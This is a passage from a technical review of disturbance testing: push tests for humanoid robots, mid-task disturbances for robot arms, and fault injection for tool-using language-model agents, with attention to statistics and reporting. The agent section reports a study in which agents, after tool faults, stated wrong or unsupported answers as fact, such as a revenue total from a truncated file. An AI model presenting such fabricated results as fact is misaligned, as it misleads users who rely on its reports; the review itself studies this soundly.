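*ADP* reports that its method raises the push threshold by 16.7% over AMP. The sweep used steps of 0.5 m/s, or 16.5 N·s for the 33 kg robot that the figures imply, so the two thresholds, 99 and 115.5 N·s, are one step apart. AMP's true threshold could be anywhere between 99 and 115.5 N·s, and ADP's anywhere between 115.5 and 132 N·s, so the real gain could be close to zero or as large as 33%.

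The table is also inconsistent. AMP's threshold is 99 N·s, so it should succeed more than 80% of the time at that impulse, but its success rate there is 73.4%. Going by the success rate, its threshold would be 82.5 N·s at most, and ADP's lead would be two steps, or 40%.

Chance may explain the contradiction. Every success rate in the paper corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 128, which suggests 32 trials in each of four directions. With 94 successes out of 128, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 80%, so another run of the sweep could have scored just above 80%. In a coarse sweep, a few falls can shift the measured threshold by a whole step. Smaller steps would help only with more trials at each one, especially near the point where the success rate crosses 80%.

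The difference in success rate is better supported. By the same calculation, ADP's true rate lies between about 85% and 95%, far outside AMP's range.

### What a fixed penalty does to an average

A robot that falls has no recovery time, so the tester must decide what to put in the average. *ADP* gives every fallen trial a fixed penalty, without stating its size. With s for the success rate, t for the average time in trials without a fall and P for the penalty, the reported average is

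average = s · t + (1 − s) · P

The controller trained on task rewards alone fell in 94.5% of its trials, so its average of 10.52 seconds consists almost entirely of penalty. If its few survivors took no longer than the penalty, P must lie between 10.5 and 11.1 seconds. The same reasoning puts the velocity penalty between 2.9 and 3.1 m/s. Removing the penalties gives these estimates:

| Score | Method | Reported average | Trials without a fall |
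|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | AMP | 4.76 s | 2.5–2.7 s |
| Recovery time | ADP | 2.48 s | 1.7 s |
| Velocity error | AMP | 1.30 m/s | 0.66–0.72 m/s |
| Velocity error | ADP | 0.84 m/s | 0.63–0.65 m/s |

*ADP* reports a 47.9% shorter recovery time than AMP and a 35.4% smaller velocity error. Among robots that stayed up, recovery time was only about a third shorter and velocity error 5 to 11% smaller. Much of the reported improvement in both metrics comes from the lower fall rate, which the success rate already measures.

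The size of the penalty also changes the reported reduction in recovery time. With the same trials, the reduction would be about 38% with a 5-second penalty and about 55% with a 20-second penalty.

Leaving out the fallen trials causes a different problem. A weak controller survives mainly the easy trials, so its average can look too good. Fu and colleagues tested a comparison controller on getting up from the floor. From the starting pose of its reference motion, it succeeded every time and took 3.84 seconds on average. From random fallen poses, it succeeded only 49.7% of the time, yet its average time dropped to 2.93 seconds, probably because the average covers only successful attempts.

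Reporting the share of trials in which the robot recovered by a deadline avoids both problems, because a trial that misses the deadline stays in the count as a failure and needs no invented recovery time. Wang and colleagues report that their policy recovered in 57.0% of trials within 3 seconds and 69.5% within 5.

A single penalty also treats all falls as equally bad. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pushed a simulated G1 with 350 to 750 N and instead scored the damage by how hard body parts hit the ground or each other, how much kinetic energy the parts carried, and how hard the joints ran into their end stops. An ordinary standing and walking policy did worse on contact forces and joint impacts than a controller that held the robot's default pose. For pushes that almost always cause a fall, these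 scores are more useful than success rates near zero.

### Converting the studies to impulse

Four of the studies use the same robot model, the G1, but converting their pushes to impulse may not give a fair ranking of the controllers. The speed changes below assume a 35 kg robot, except in *ADP*, which specifies the speed directly.

| Study | Push | Largest impulse shown or tested | Change in speed | Where it acts |
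|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 50–300 N for 0.1 s | 30 N·s | 0.9 m/s | Torso |
| Wang and colleagues | 50–200 N for 0.2 s | 40 N·s | 1.1 m/s | Pelvis |
| *HAFO* | 250 N for 0.2 s, in two demonstrations | 50 N·s | 1.4 m/s | Not specified |
| *ADP* | Velocity push of 1.5–4.5 m/s | 148.5 N·s | 4.5 m/s | Whole body at once |

Liu's policy recovered from 68% of its 30 N·s pushes, while ADP survived 91.4% of pushes more than three times as large. The tests differ, so these rates don't show that ADP is three times as robust. A force on the torso can turn the body, but a velocity push does not. Liu's robot has to return to stable standing, while ADP's only has to avoid a fall. Wang and colleagues' robot may be dancing on a staircase when it is pushed. Their published rates also pool all four force levels, so the rates can't be used to find a push threshold.

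Liu's G1 weighs 35 kg and *ADP*'s about 33 kg, so even robots of the same model differ slightly. Mass matters much more when comparing different models. *HAFO* also ran its controller on the 70 kg H1-2, whose speed changes by only 0.7 m/s under a 50 N·s push.

Even within a single study, comparing pushes by force alone can mislead if their durations differ. Liu trained with pushes of 50 to 200 N that lasted one control step (0.02 seconds) and tested with pushes that lasted 0.1 seconds, so a 200 N test push had five times the impulse of a 200 N training push. The hardest test push had 1.5 times the maximum training force but 7.5 times the maximum training impulse.

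*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) fixes the force for each body part (150 N on the pelvis, 250 N on the torso, 50 N on a foot) and varies the duration at random up to a limit. At the longest limit, 0.3 seconds, the impulses range from almost nothing to 75 N·s on the torso, but only to 15 N·s on a foot. A fall rate from that test is an average over all these pushes, so it doesn't show how often the robot falls from a push of a given strength.

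Some differences between tests are hard to identify from the published description. Liu's policy recovered from 85.0% of 150 N pushes in one table and 93.5% in another, with 200 trials each. If the two tests were identical, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. With a wall nearby, the policy recovered every time, even when the wall was 1.4 m away, farther than the robot is tall, or the push was directed away from it. Bracing against the wall cannot plausibly explain all of this, so something else probably differs between the tests.

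### Forces that last a second or longer

The sustained and one-second forces in *HAFO* require different things from a controller than a 0.1-second shove does, and the pendulum model gives a rough estimate of the difference.

Suppose the 35 kg robot from the earlier example shifts its centre of pressure to its toes the moment a force F begins, and does not step. The capture point reaches the toes just as the force ends, after a time T, when

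F = (mgr/z) / (1 − e^(−ωT))

Here r is the 0.1 m from the centre of the body to the toes. The largest forces the robot can withstand are:

| Duration | Largest force | Impulse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 157 N | 16 N·s |
| 0.2 s | 93 N | 19 N·s |
| 1 s | 50 N | 50 N·s |
| Without end | 49 N | No limit |

For a robot that stands still, a one-second force is almost as hard to withstand as one that never stops, because the robot tips in much less than a second. Its limit for a push that long depends on the force and hardly at all on the duration. The robot can just withstand a 50 N·s impulse spread over a second, but the same impulse within 0.2 seconds is far more than it can resist without stepping. HAFO's demonstrations with 250 N for 0.2 seconds must therefore involve more than the ankles.

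Removing a steady force also disturbs the robot. To balance against 49 N on its back, a robot leans until its body is 10 cm behind its centre of pressure. If the force then stops, the robot is 10 cm off balance, as if somebody had pushed it the other way with 13 N·s. A one-second force can test this release, but a force that grows until the robot falls does not.

### How many pushes a claim needs

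Suppose a robot survives 10 pushes out of 10. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 10 successes in a row is (1 − p)^10. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 26%, so at 95% confidence the robot's failure rate could still be as high as about one push in four. Weng and colleagues used the same formula to decide when to stop testing, but solved it for the number of trials instead of the failure rate.

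| Pushes without a fall | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Published limits differ slightly because some methods allow for error in both directions. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a success rate, and gives 72–100% for 10 successes in 10 trials. With one failure, the range widens to 60–98%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, puts the two-sided lower limit for 20 successes in 20 trials at 83.2%.

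Fu and colleagues kicked their robot 21 times while it walked or ran, and after 20 of those kicks it moved again without an emergency shutdown. Results from real robots rarely rest on more trials than this. The 95% Wilson interval for the recovery rate is 77 to 99%, and it applies only to kicks like theirs.

Comparing two controllers takes many more trials than testing one. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, the 95% interval near a 50% success rate is about ±30 percentage points with 10 trials and ±10 with 100.

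A graded score can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case in which a difference that takes 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish takes 18 with a graded score. In a push test, the graded score could be how far the capture point strayed. The tester would still have to decide what score to give a fall, so the penalty problem returns if falls are common.

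Matched trials also help to compare controllers. *iGPC* tested every controller on 512 matched pushes in each range of strength. For pushes that changed the robot's speed by 2.0 to 2.5 m/s, the controller that used only its legs fell in 18.36% of trials, while two that could grab the rail fell in 4.69% and 4.88%. The rail clearly helped, but the two controllers that could grab it differed by only one fall in 512 trials.

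All these calculations assume independent trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which bounds the failure rates of learned policies, draws a new starting state and new noise for every trial to meet this assumption. If a simulator repeats the same push from the same state with no noise, 4,096 copies of the robot amount to one trial. Wang and colleagues ran 78,680 push trials per controller on motions from outside the training set, but those trials reuse 281 ten-second segments of motion. On a real robot, sharing a floor, operator or session across trials can also make results correlated.

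The trials also test only one trained network. Retraining from a different random seed can produce a noticeably better or worse policy, and pushing the first policy more times will not reveal that variation. *ROOF* reports the best saved version from each method's training runs, which is a reasonable way to choose a controller to deploy but tends to overstate how well a typical run performs.

### What a push result must state

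A reader can interpret a push result, and another laboratory can repeat it, if the report gives:

- **The push.** Force and duration, or the change in speed for a velocity push. On hardware, also how the testers measured it, since a push by hand usually has no known size.
- **The robot.** Its mass and the height of its centre of mass, which convert an impulse into a shift of the capture point.
- **Contact point and direction.** Where on the body the push lands, with a separate result for each direction.
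- **The moment.** What the robot was doing, on what ground, and when in the stride the push arrived, or that the timing varied at random.
- **The choice of pushes.** Whether the testers used a fixed list, random draws or an adversary, and how the pushes compare with those in training.
- **The rule for recovery.** The limits on contact, height, tilt, heading and speed that apply, the deadline, and how long the robot must stay within the limits.
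- **The result without a push.** How often the same controller meets the same rule when nobody disturbs it.
- **The number of trials.** How many for each push, what varied between them, how many separately trained policies they cover, and the range of success rates they leave possible.
- **The threshold.** The success rate it requires and the spacing of the pushes around it. Because a robot can fall at one force and survive a larger one, the success rates at all tested pushes belong in the report too.
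- **Fallen trials.** Whether averages of time and error leave them out or give them a penalty, and how large the penalty is.

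## What robot manipulation can borrow from push tests

A robot arm bolted to a table cannot fall over, so a push test for manipulation has to disturb something other than balance and define failure differently. Testers can disturb the arm, the object it handles, or the surrounding scene.

The most direct way to adapt a push test to a robot arm is to push the arm, but this can break it. A legged robot yields to a push by stepping, while a fixed arm passes the load into its joints and mount. Because of this risk, *RobustVLA* (2025), a study of how learned arm policies cope with noise, leaves external forces out of its real-robot tests and instead disturbs the motor calibration and the communication with the motors.

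Scene changes include switching off the lights, moving a camera or adding an obstacle. Object changes include sliding the object across the table, tipping it over or pulling it out of the gripper. Some changes also undo finished work, which is a separate problem.

### An object in the hand and an object on the table

An object in a robot's hand resembles a standing robot because it falls if the grip fails. Suppose two fingers each squeeze a 0.3 kg cup with a force of 10 N, and the friction coefficient is 0.5. Friction can support 2 × 0.5 × 10 = 10 N, and the cup's weight uses about 3 N of that. A downward pull of less than 7 N therefore does not make the cup slip, however long it lasts. If the grip force stays the same, a 15 N pull makes the cup slip about 1 cm when it lasts 0.02 seconds and about 13 cm, out of the hand, when it lasts 0.1 seconds. A grip test therefore has to report both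 force and duration, as a push test does.

A walking robot has to respond to a push within a fraction of a second because its capture point keeps moving away from its feet. If somebody slides a cup 10 cm across a table, the cup stays there, so an arm that responds a second late usually loses only that second, unless the gripper has already knocked the cup over. The harder part is detecting that the cup has moved and then producing sensible movements from a situation that may never have come up in training.

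### Random forces in training, and a shifted block

For years, researchers have applied random forces to objects in simulated training. OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) used them to train a policy for a robot hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) trained a policy entirely in simulation with automatic domain randomization, which generates steadily harder training conditions. The policy then solved the cube with a real five-fingered hand.

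Later hand policies follow the same pattern. *AnyRotate* (2024) applies disturbance forces to its objects with a probability of 0.25 and a decay of 0.99, so the forces arrive at random and then fade. *DextrAH-RGB* (2024) starts with no disturbance and widens the range to accelerations of 0 to 10. If the unit is m/s², the largest force is about equal to the object's weight. *Mana* (2026), which trains hands to use tools, including articulated ones, draws random forces whose typical size is 5 to 20% of the tool's weight and holds each for several steps. *DextrAH-RGB* and *Mana* both scale the force to the object's mass, so light and heavy objects undergo similar accelerations, as two robots do under the same velocity push.

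These forces train a policy to keep hold of an object, which is only part of recovery. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), a method that learns from human demonstrations, showed a different response. In one real-world task, it pushed a T-shaped block onto a target outline in 95% of scored trials. In a separate episode, the researchers shifted the block while the robot was making fine adjustments. The robot immediately started pushing from the opposite side and corrected the error.

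This shows that the policy can respond to a moved object, but not how far the block can move or how often the response works. By the formula for runs without a failure, one success in one trial is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95%.

Papers still use demonstrations of this kind. *ARSTAG* (2026) shows an arm regrasping a brick and a screw after an operator moved them, but these are selected recordings, separate from the 40 trials used to calculate its success rate. *VOFA* (2026) shows a humanoid repositioning itself after somebody disturbs the box it is pushing, and describes the result as qualitative.

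### Three tests that disturb a task midway

Three studies from 2026 go further and include a planned disturbance in every test run. All three test vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands.

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds 8,000 pairs of simulated runs from LIBERO, a widely used set of tabletop tasks. In the first run, the policy works undisturbed while the evaluator records its actions. The second run starts from the same state and replays those actions until the gripper first comes within 18 cm of a chosen object. The simulator then makes one change, such as moving the target, and the policy takes over. The first run serves as an undisturbed control, which push tests often lack.

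Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Familiar Future*, also used LIBERO. They disturbed each run once, usually near the moment of the grasp, by shifting the gripper, shifting the object or laying it on its side. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, used two real arms to pour water, cook vegetables, tidy a desk and fold a towel. In each disturbed trial, an operator moved an object, made it slip or interfered with the arms on a preset schedule. The operator did not know which policy was running.

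| Study | When the disturbance comes | Policy | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed | Disturbed trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gripper within 18 cm of the object | π0.5 | 79.7% | 65.7% | 8,000 |
| Shin and colleagues | Near the grasp | UD-VLA | 91.3% | 56.3% | 480 |
| Liufu and colleagues | At a scheduled stage of the task | π0.5 | 25.0% | 20.0% | 40 |

The drops in the last three columns aren't comparable. The policy that Liufu and colleagues disturbed failed three-quarters of its undisturbed trials, so its success rate had little room to fall. On the desk task, it succeeded in three of ten trials with a disturbance and two of ten without one.

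Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting the share of its undisturbed successes that each policy lost. SmolVLA, a small VLA, had the smallest overall drop of the fourteen policies, 11.0 percentage points. But it completed only 26.1% of its undisturbed runs, and the change caused 56.1% of those to fail. MolmoAct2 dropped by 13.4 points but lost 20.8% of its successes, so it is the more robust policy.

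Moving the target lowered the policies' scores by 23.9 to 52.5 points, while inserting an obstacle lowered them by 1.8 to 8.3. Part of the drop from moving the target may come from tasks that became impossible. Automatic checks confirmed that each moved object was visible, supported and inside the workspace, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the checks don't prove that every changed task can still be completed.

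Paired runs can also differ by chance. A policy called HiMem-WAM succeeded 72.6% of the time with a camera shift and 72.5% without one, but 66 cases changed from success to failure and 67 from failure to success. A single pair therefore proves little, as with the two nearly identical ram impacts on Digit that ended differently.

### Disturbances in every training run

Random pushes are a standard part of training for walking policies. Manipulation researchers also use them when training with reinforcement learning in simulation, as with the robot hands above. Most general-purpose arm policies learn by imitation instead. A person steers the arm through a task many times, and a network learns to output the person's action for each camera image. Nearly all the demonstrations go well, so the network gets almost no examples of a gripper that has closed on nothing.

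Including pushes in the training recordings helped Carroll and colleagues' imitation policy keep its balance while standing. However, their expert was a simulated policy, which they could push as often as they liked. With a human demonstrator, someone has to set up each disturbance, and the demonstrator has to correct it by hand.

Arm policies do much worse from unfamiliar states. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected simulated states in which a task had gone off course, for example because the gripper had lost its object. The policy UnifoLM succeeded in 98.83% of LIBERO runs from the normal starting position and in 48.00% from the off-course states. π0.5 succeeded slightly less often from the normal start (94.17%) but more often from the off-course states (64.40%).

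These recovery rates depend partly on which states are tested. Li and colleagues kept only states from which a group of four reference policies recovered in 10 to 90% of trials, and both UnifoLM and π0.5 belonged to that group. The rates also depend on which policy's failures the states came from. In the team's tests on two-armed tasks, policies recovered from 15 to 20% of states taken from their own failures, while other policies recovered from 58 to 70% of the same states. A test built from one policy's failures is biased against that policy, just as an attacker trained against one walking controller makes another controller look stronger.

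Policies also recover poorly from mistakes they make without being disturbed. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports that, on a real low-cost arm, π0.5 recovered from 30.77% of its errors and SmolVLA from 3.23%. These percentages match 12 recoveries out of 39 errors and 1 out of 31, so the samples appear small.

Adding demonstrations of recovery to a policy's training data may help it recover only slightly more often. For *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four people recorded 3,184 recoveries in simulation. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.6% of normal runs but recovered from 15.6% of failure states. Training with the recorded recoveries raised its recovery rate to 17.8%.

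Liufu and colleagues found that the way training uses the recordings can matter more than their number. A recording of a recovery begins with a mistake, and a network that imitates all of it learns the mistake too. They tried several remedies on the towel task, with ten real trials per figure:

| Training data | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
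| Recoveries added, with the mistakes cut out | 40% | 20% |
| Larger mixed set of successes, failures and recoveries, no labels | 20% | 20% |
| Same mixed set, each moment labelled by how useful its actions are | 70% | 70% |

The network learns from the labels which actions to reproduce, and on the robot the policy always receives the highest label as an input. When a walking policy is trained, the reward sorts the actions automatically. The towel result alone is only suggestive, because with ten trials the 95% range for the success rate is 40 to 89% for seven successes and 6 to 51% for two. Including the water-pouring task makes the evidence firmer. Across both tasks, the labelled policy succeeded in 15 of 20 disturbed trials, compared with 4 of 20 for π0.5.

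### A graded range of sizes, and a threshold

Manipulation tests rarely vary the size of a disturbance in steps. Liufu and colleagues fixed the nominal size of each disturbance in their schedule but don't report the sizes, so readers can't tell whether an object moved 2 cm or 20 cm. The four difficulty levels in *LIBERO-RECOVER* sort failures by the kind of correction they need, from repeating a grasp to clearing an obstruction, and not by how far anything moved.

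Zhang and colleagues tested each type of change at two fixed settings. Every policy's success rate differed by 12 to 36 points between the two settings for at least one type of change. The settings used different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to the size of the change alone, but it suggests that testing at a single setting can give misleading results.

Their camera experiment is closer to a push test. They moved the camera by 25, 50 or 100% of the full shift and tested a policy called X-VLA on the same 1,000 cases each time. Without a shift, the policy succeeded in 68.2% of the cases.

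| Camera shift | Shifted from the start | Shifted midway |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36.0% | 51.7% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 29.1% |
| 100% | 1.3% | 12.4% |

If the threshold is defined as the largest shift at which the policy keeps at least 80% of its undisturbed success, the policy would have to succeed in at least 54.6% of cases. It falls short of that even at the smallest shift tested, a quarter of the full shift. Its threshold is therefore below that, and finding it would require testing smaller shifts. Push tests of walking robots have the same problem when the first push is already too strong for the robot to recover.

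X-VLA did better in the column where the camera moved midway, probably because it had already brought the gripper close to the object. When a policy fails after a change, only a run that starts in the changed situation can show whether the new situation itself or the midway change caused the failure.

Grading disturbances in manipulation is difficult partly because they have no common measure like impulse. A cup sliding 10 cm, a cup tipping over and a gripper opening for a second can't sensibly be placed on one scale, so each type of disturbance needs its own. Within one type, though, grading is easier than for a legged robot, because a ruler can measure how far a cup moved and no ram is needed.

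### Timing, and the delay before the next image

Manipulation research has adopted recorded timing more fully than any other push-test practice. Liufu and colleagues tie each disturbance to a stage of the task because one at a fixed time would hit fast and slow policies at different points. Zhang and colleagues' 18 cm rule serves the same purpose. By comparison, many push tests don't control when in the stride the push lands.

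The delay between camera images also matters for arms. Many VLAs produce a batch of actions, called an action chunk, and carry out several before processing another image. In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026), a real arm executes 25 actions at 30 per second, so up to 0.83 seconds can pass between images. An arm moving at 20 cm/s covers about 17 cm in that time, nearly the whole distance at which Zhang and colleagues trigger their changes. A walking robot's gyroscope registers a push at the next reading, and the policy acts on it 0.02 seconds later.

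It is unclear whether taking images more often solves the problem. Liu and colleagues found that recovery became less likely as the chunk grew from 4 to 32 actions. Zhang and colleagues varied how many actions four policies executed between images, from 2 to 16. In all 18 combinations tested, success rates were 11 to 23 points lower with a change than without one. X-VLA did worse with more frequent images, succeeding in 10.8% of changed runs with a new image every 2 actions and 39.2% with one every 16.

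A new image also doesn't guarantee a useful response. Shin and colleagues help a policy recover by giving it an image, generated before the task began, of how the scene should look a little later. Success rose from 56.3% to 74.0% when the evaluator told the method exactly when the disturbance happened, and was 64.4% when a detector had to find that moment from the arm's joint readings. On the long tasks, the difference was larger, with 87.5% success when the method was told the moment and 63.3% when it relied on the detector. Joint readings don't directly show that a cup moved before the gripper touched it, so a detector that uses the camera might do better.

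On real arms, the operator's reaction time adds further uncertainty. The study of visual disruptions avoids this by pausing the arm for three seconds while an operator switches off the lights or covers a camera with mesh. The pause makes the timing repeatable, but the test then doesn't cover changes that happen while the arm is moving.

### Recovery time

Most manipulation benchmarks record only whether the robot finishes the task within a step limit. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) shows a simulated run in which π0.5, with an altered camera angle, drops a bowl, picks it up again and puts it on the plate. This run counts as a success, just as it would have without the drop.

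Recovery time would separate those two runs. A usable definition is the time from the disturbance to a secure grasp, minus the time the same policy needs from the same point without a disturbance. The subtraction is necessary because some policies are slow even when undisturbed. Runs that never succeed raise the same problem as falls in push tests and can be handled the same way, by reporting the share of runs that recovered by each of several deadlines.

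The step limit complicates comparisons between recovery tests. Zhang and colleagues keep the original limit after a change, so a slow recovery can become a failure. Li and colleagues give the policy the full number of steps again, starting from the off-course state. Neither rule is wrong, but a policy that recovers slowly will score better under the second.

### A graded test of one grasp

The test proposed here borrows all of these practices except the disturbances in training. An arm picks up a cup 5 cm wide with a gripper that opens to 8 cm. During the reach, the tester moves the cup sideways by 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 cm. The gripper has 1.5 cm of clearance on each side, so it can grasp the cup after a smaller shift without changing its plan, and the 2 cm shift is just beyond that limit. Larger shifts are not always harder, since a finger may hit the cup after a 5 cm shift, while after a 20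 cm shift the gripper closes on air and can try again.

The cup moves when the gripper is 30, 15 or 5 cm away. Pulling the cup by a thread up to a stop can set how far it moves and keep the operator's hand out of the camera's view. An overhead camera then records where the cup actually went and how far away the gripper was. Running 20 trials of each of the 15 combinations makes 300 trials, or 10 hours at 2 minutes each. The trial order should be random, and the operator shouldn't know which policy is running.

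The 60 trials without a shift serve as the control, but they don't show whether the policy can grasp a cup that starts in a shifted position. A careful tester therefore adds 20 undisturbed trials from each of the four shifted positions. If the policy fails those as well, the problem is the cup's position rather than its sudden movement.

Even then, the estimates are rough. If the policy succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92%. If the threshold is the largest shift with at least 80% success, a policy whose true rate at a given shift is exactly 80% would pass there in only 63% of tests, and one with a true rate of 65% would pass in 12%. Fitting a single curve to all 300 trials uses the data better than judging each combination separately, provided success falls steadily with distance.

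| Test on one real arm | Trials | Time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Five distances, three moments, 20 trials each | 300 | 10 hours |
| The same, plus starts from the four shifted positions | 380 | 12 hours 40 minutes |
| The first test in eight directions | 2,400 | 80 hours |
| As many disturbances as one walking policy meets in training | 300,000 | 10,000 hours |

The last row uses the estimate for Rudin and colleagues' training run, and 10,000 hours is more than a year of continuous work. A simulator with 4,096 arms could run 273 trials of each of the 15 combinations in one batch, which would narrow the uncertainty around an 80% success rate to about 5 percentage points either way. Policies that use camera images are slower to simulate because each arm needs rendered images and its own pass through a large network.

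Tests of this size are still feasible, since Zhang and colleagues ran each of fourteen policies 16,000 times in simulation. Their benchmark already has 1,000 cases in which the target moves. Dividing these evenly among five distances would give 200 cases per distance, and each policy's success rate could be plotted against distance. Researchers could then use the ten hours on a real arm to check whether the real success rate starts to drop at the same distance.

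## What tests of software agents can borrow from push tests

A software agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, which are programs for jobs such as reading a file, querying a database or booking a flight. The model receives the task as text and writes a tool call. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the conversation history, and the model uses the full history to write its next call. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of calls.

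The closest thing to pushing such an agent is to make a tool go wrong in the middle of a task. Engineers call this fault injection, and they used it on conventional software long before language models existed. The parts of the two tests correspond roughly as follows:

| Walking robot | Software agent |
|---|---|
| Push | Fault, such as a failed call or a wrong result |
| Positions and speeds of the body | Files, databases and the conversation history |
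| Fall | Failed task |
| Return to the commanded motion | Finishing the task as if nothing had gone wrong |

A legged robot can fall if it responds too slowly to a push, but a slow response usually does a software agent little harm because its files stay as they are while the model computes its next call. The same is true in manipulation when someone slides a cup across a table. But a wrong number stays in the agent's conversation history and can affect every later step. A failed task can also look like a success, unlike a fall.

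### Failed calls, wrong results and a wrong first step

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as trading shares or booking travel in a simulated environment, and injected at most one fault per run. The models were a standard and a reasoning version from each of three families (Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen), and they made 1,920 runs in total. Another language model judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. A run counted as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model.

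| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Recovered | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Tool no longer available | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Plausible but wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

The first three faults produce an error message, but the last does not. Agents missed many of the wrong values, yet these hardly changed the recovery rate. Kraishan points out that the recovery score covers only the environment, and a wrong value that the agent only reads can change what it tells the user without changing the environment.

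In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) checked the final answers instead. They injected nine types of fault into 30 tasks with known correct answers, which agents carried out on real files and databases. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the share of correct answers ranged from 19% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. These rates depend on both an agent's ability to do the task and its ability to recover from faults.

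The researchers also separated two kinds of failure. In 37.1% of runs, the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. In 17.3%, it stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. One agent received a truncated file with half the rows, summed them, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A score that counts only finished tasks doesn't distinguish these failures, though users would much prefer the first kind.

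A test can also put the fault in one of the agent's own earlier steps. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), the test software intercepts the agent's first call and replaces one argument with a valid but wrong one, for example Manchester instead of London. The agent can discover the change only from the result. *ParaRecover* (2026) plants errors in recorded runs at two levels of difficulty. At the easier level the error is in the previous round, and at the harder level errors have spread through several rounds or new errors have appeared.

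### Why a faulted run needs two fault-free runs

Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks with no faults injected. The tester repeats those 70 tasks with one fault injected in each, and the agent solves 49. The recovery rate appears to be 70%, and the faults appear to have caused all 21 failures.

However, a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose a second fault-free run solves only 63 of the 70 tasks. The fair comparison is then 49 against 63, or about 78%, and the fault accounts for about 14 lost tasks instead of 21.

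The first figure is too low because the tester used only the 70 tasks that the agent had just solved, and some of those successes were lucky. If the agent ran all 100 tasks again without the fault, it would probably solve about 70, made up of 63 of the original 70 and about seven of the 30 it failed the first time. Running the fault test on all 100 tasks therefore avoids the bias. If the fault lowers every task's chance of success by the same proportion, the agent would solve about 54 of the 100, which is again close to 78% of 70.

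The 78% is still a rough estimate, with a 95% range of about 65 to 92% if the two runs of the 70 tasks are independent. Comparing the runs task by task gives more information. Suppose 17 tasks succeeded only without the fault, three succeeded only with it, and the other 50 had the same result both times. If the fault had no effect, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time.

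Kraishan's data show how much the second fault-free run matters. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Agents recovered from a timeout in 59.6% of runs, about 94% of that baseline, so the timeout did not cause every failure to recover. After losing a tool, agents kept 63% of their usual performance, and only this drop was clearly larger than ordinary variation.

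*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) paired each faulted run with one fault-free run that used the same random seed. Its agents solved 83.54% of tasks when no fault was introduced, and on those tasks they recovered from 46.72% of faults. Sharing a seed works well in robot simulation, where *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) starts both runs of a pair from the same state with the same policy seed. But Sah and colleagues acknowledge that providers of hosted language models do not guarantee identical output from identical input. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that even a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, does not make code generation repeatable.

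Tests of agents therefore need repeated runs, and detecting small differences takes many of them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents on 500 tasks in which detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 9 runs of the whole set, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36.

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) reports matched pairs as wins, losses and ties. Gupta tested whether advice on recovery helped agents more than a neutral reminder to continue, using a real installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. With the model GPT-4o mini, the advice won 2 pairs, lost 20 and tied 194. In all 20 losses, the advised agent met a temporary limit on the number of requests, then stopped and reported that the task was incomplete.

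Gupta also keeps runs with unknown outcomes in the count. With GPT-4.1, 28 of 216 pairs lacked an outcome for at least one run. In the observed pairs, runs with the advice did better by 1.06 points, but depending on the missing outcomes, the difference across all 216 pairs could be anywhere from a loss of 4.63 points to a gain of 11.11. Push tests need to treat trials cut short by an emergency stop the same way.

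### Faults in every routine evaluation

Routine testing with disturbances carries over well to software agents, because injecting a fault takes little more effort than simulating a push. Yet *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares itself with six common agent benchmarks and lists none with full fault injection and only one with partial support.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and injects faults without changing either. They ran 25 tasks with two sizes of the same open model and three agent frameworks, the software that runs the loop around a model. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one.

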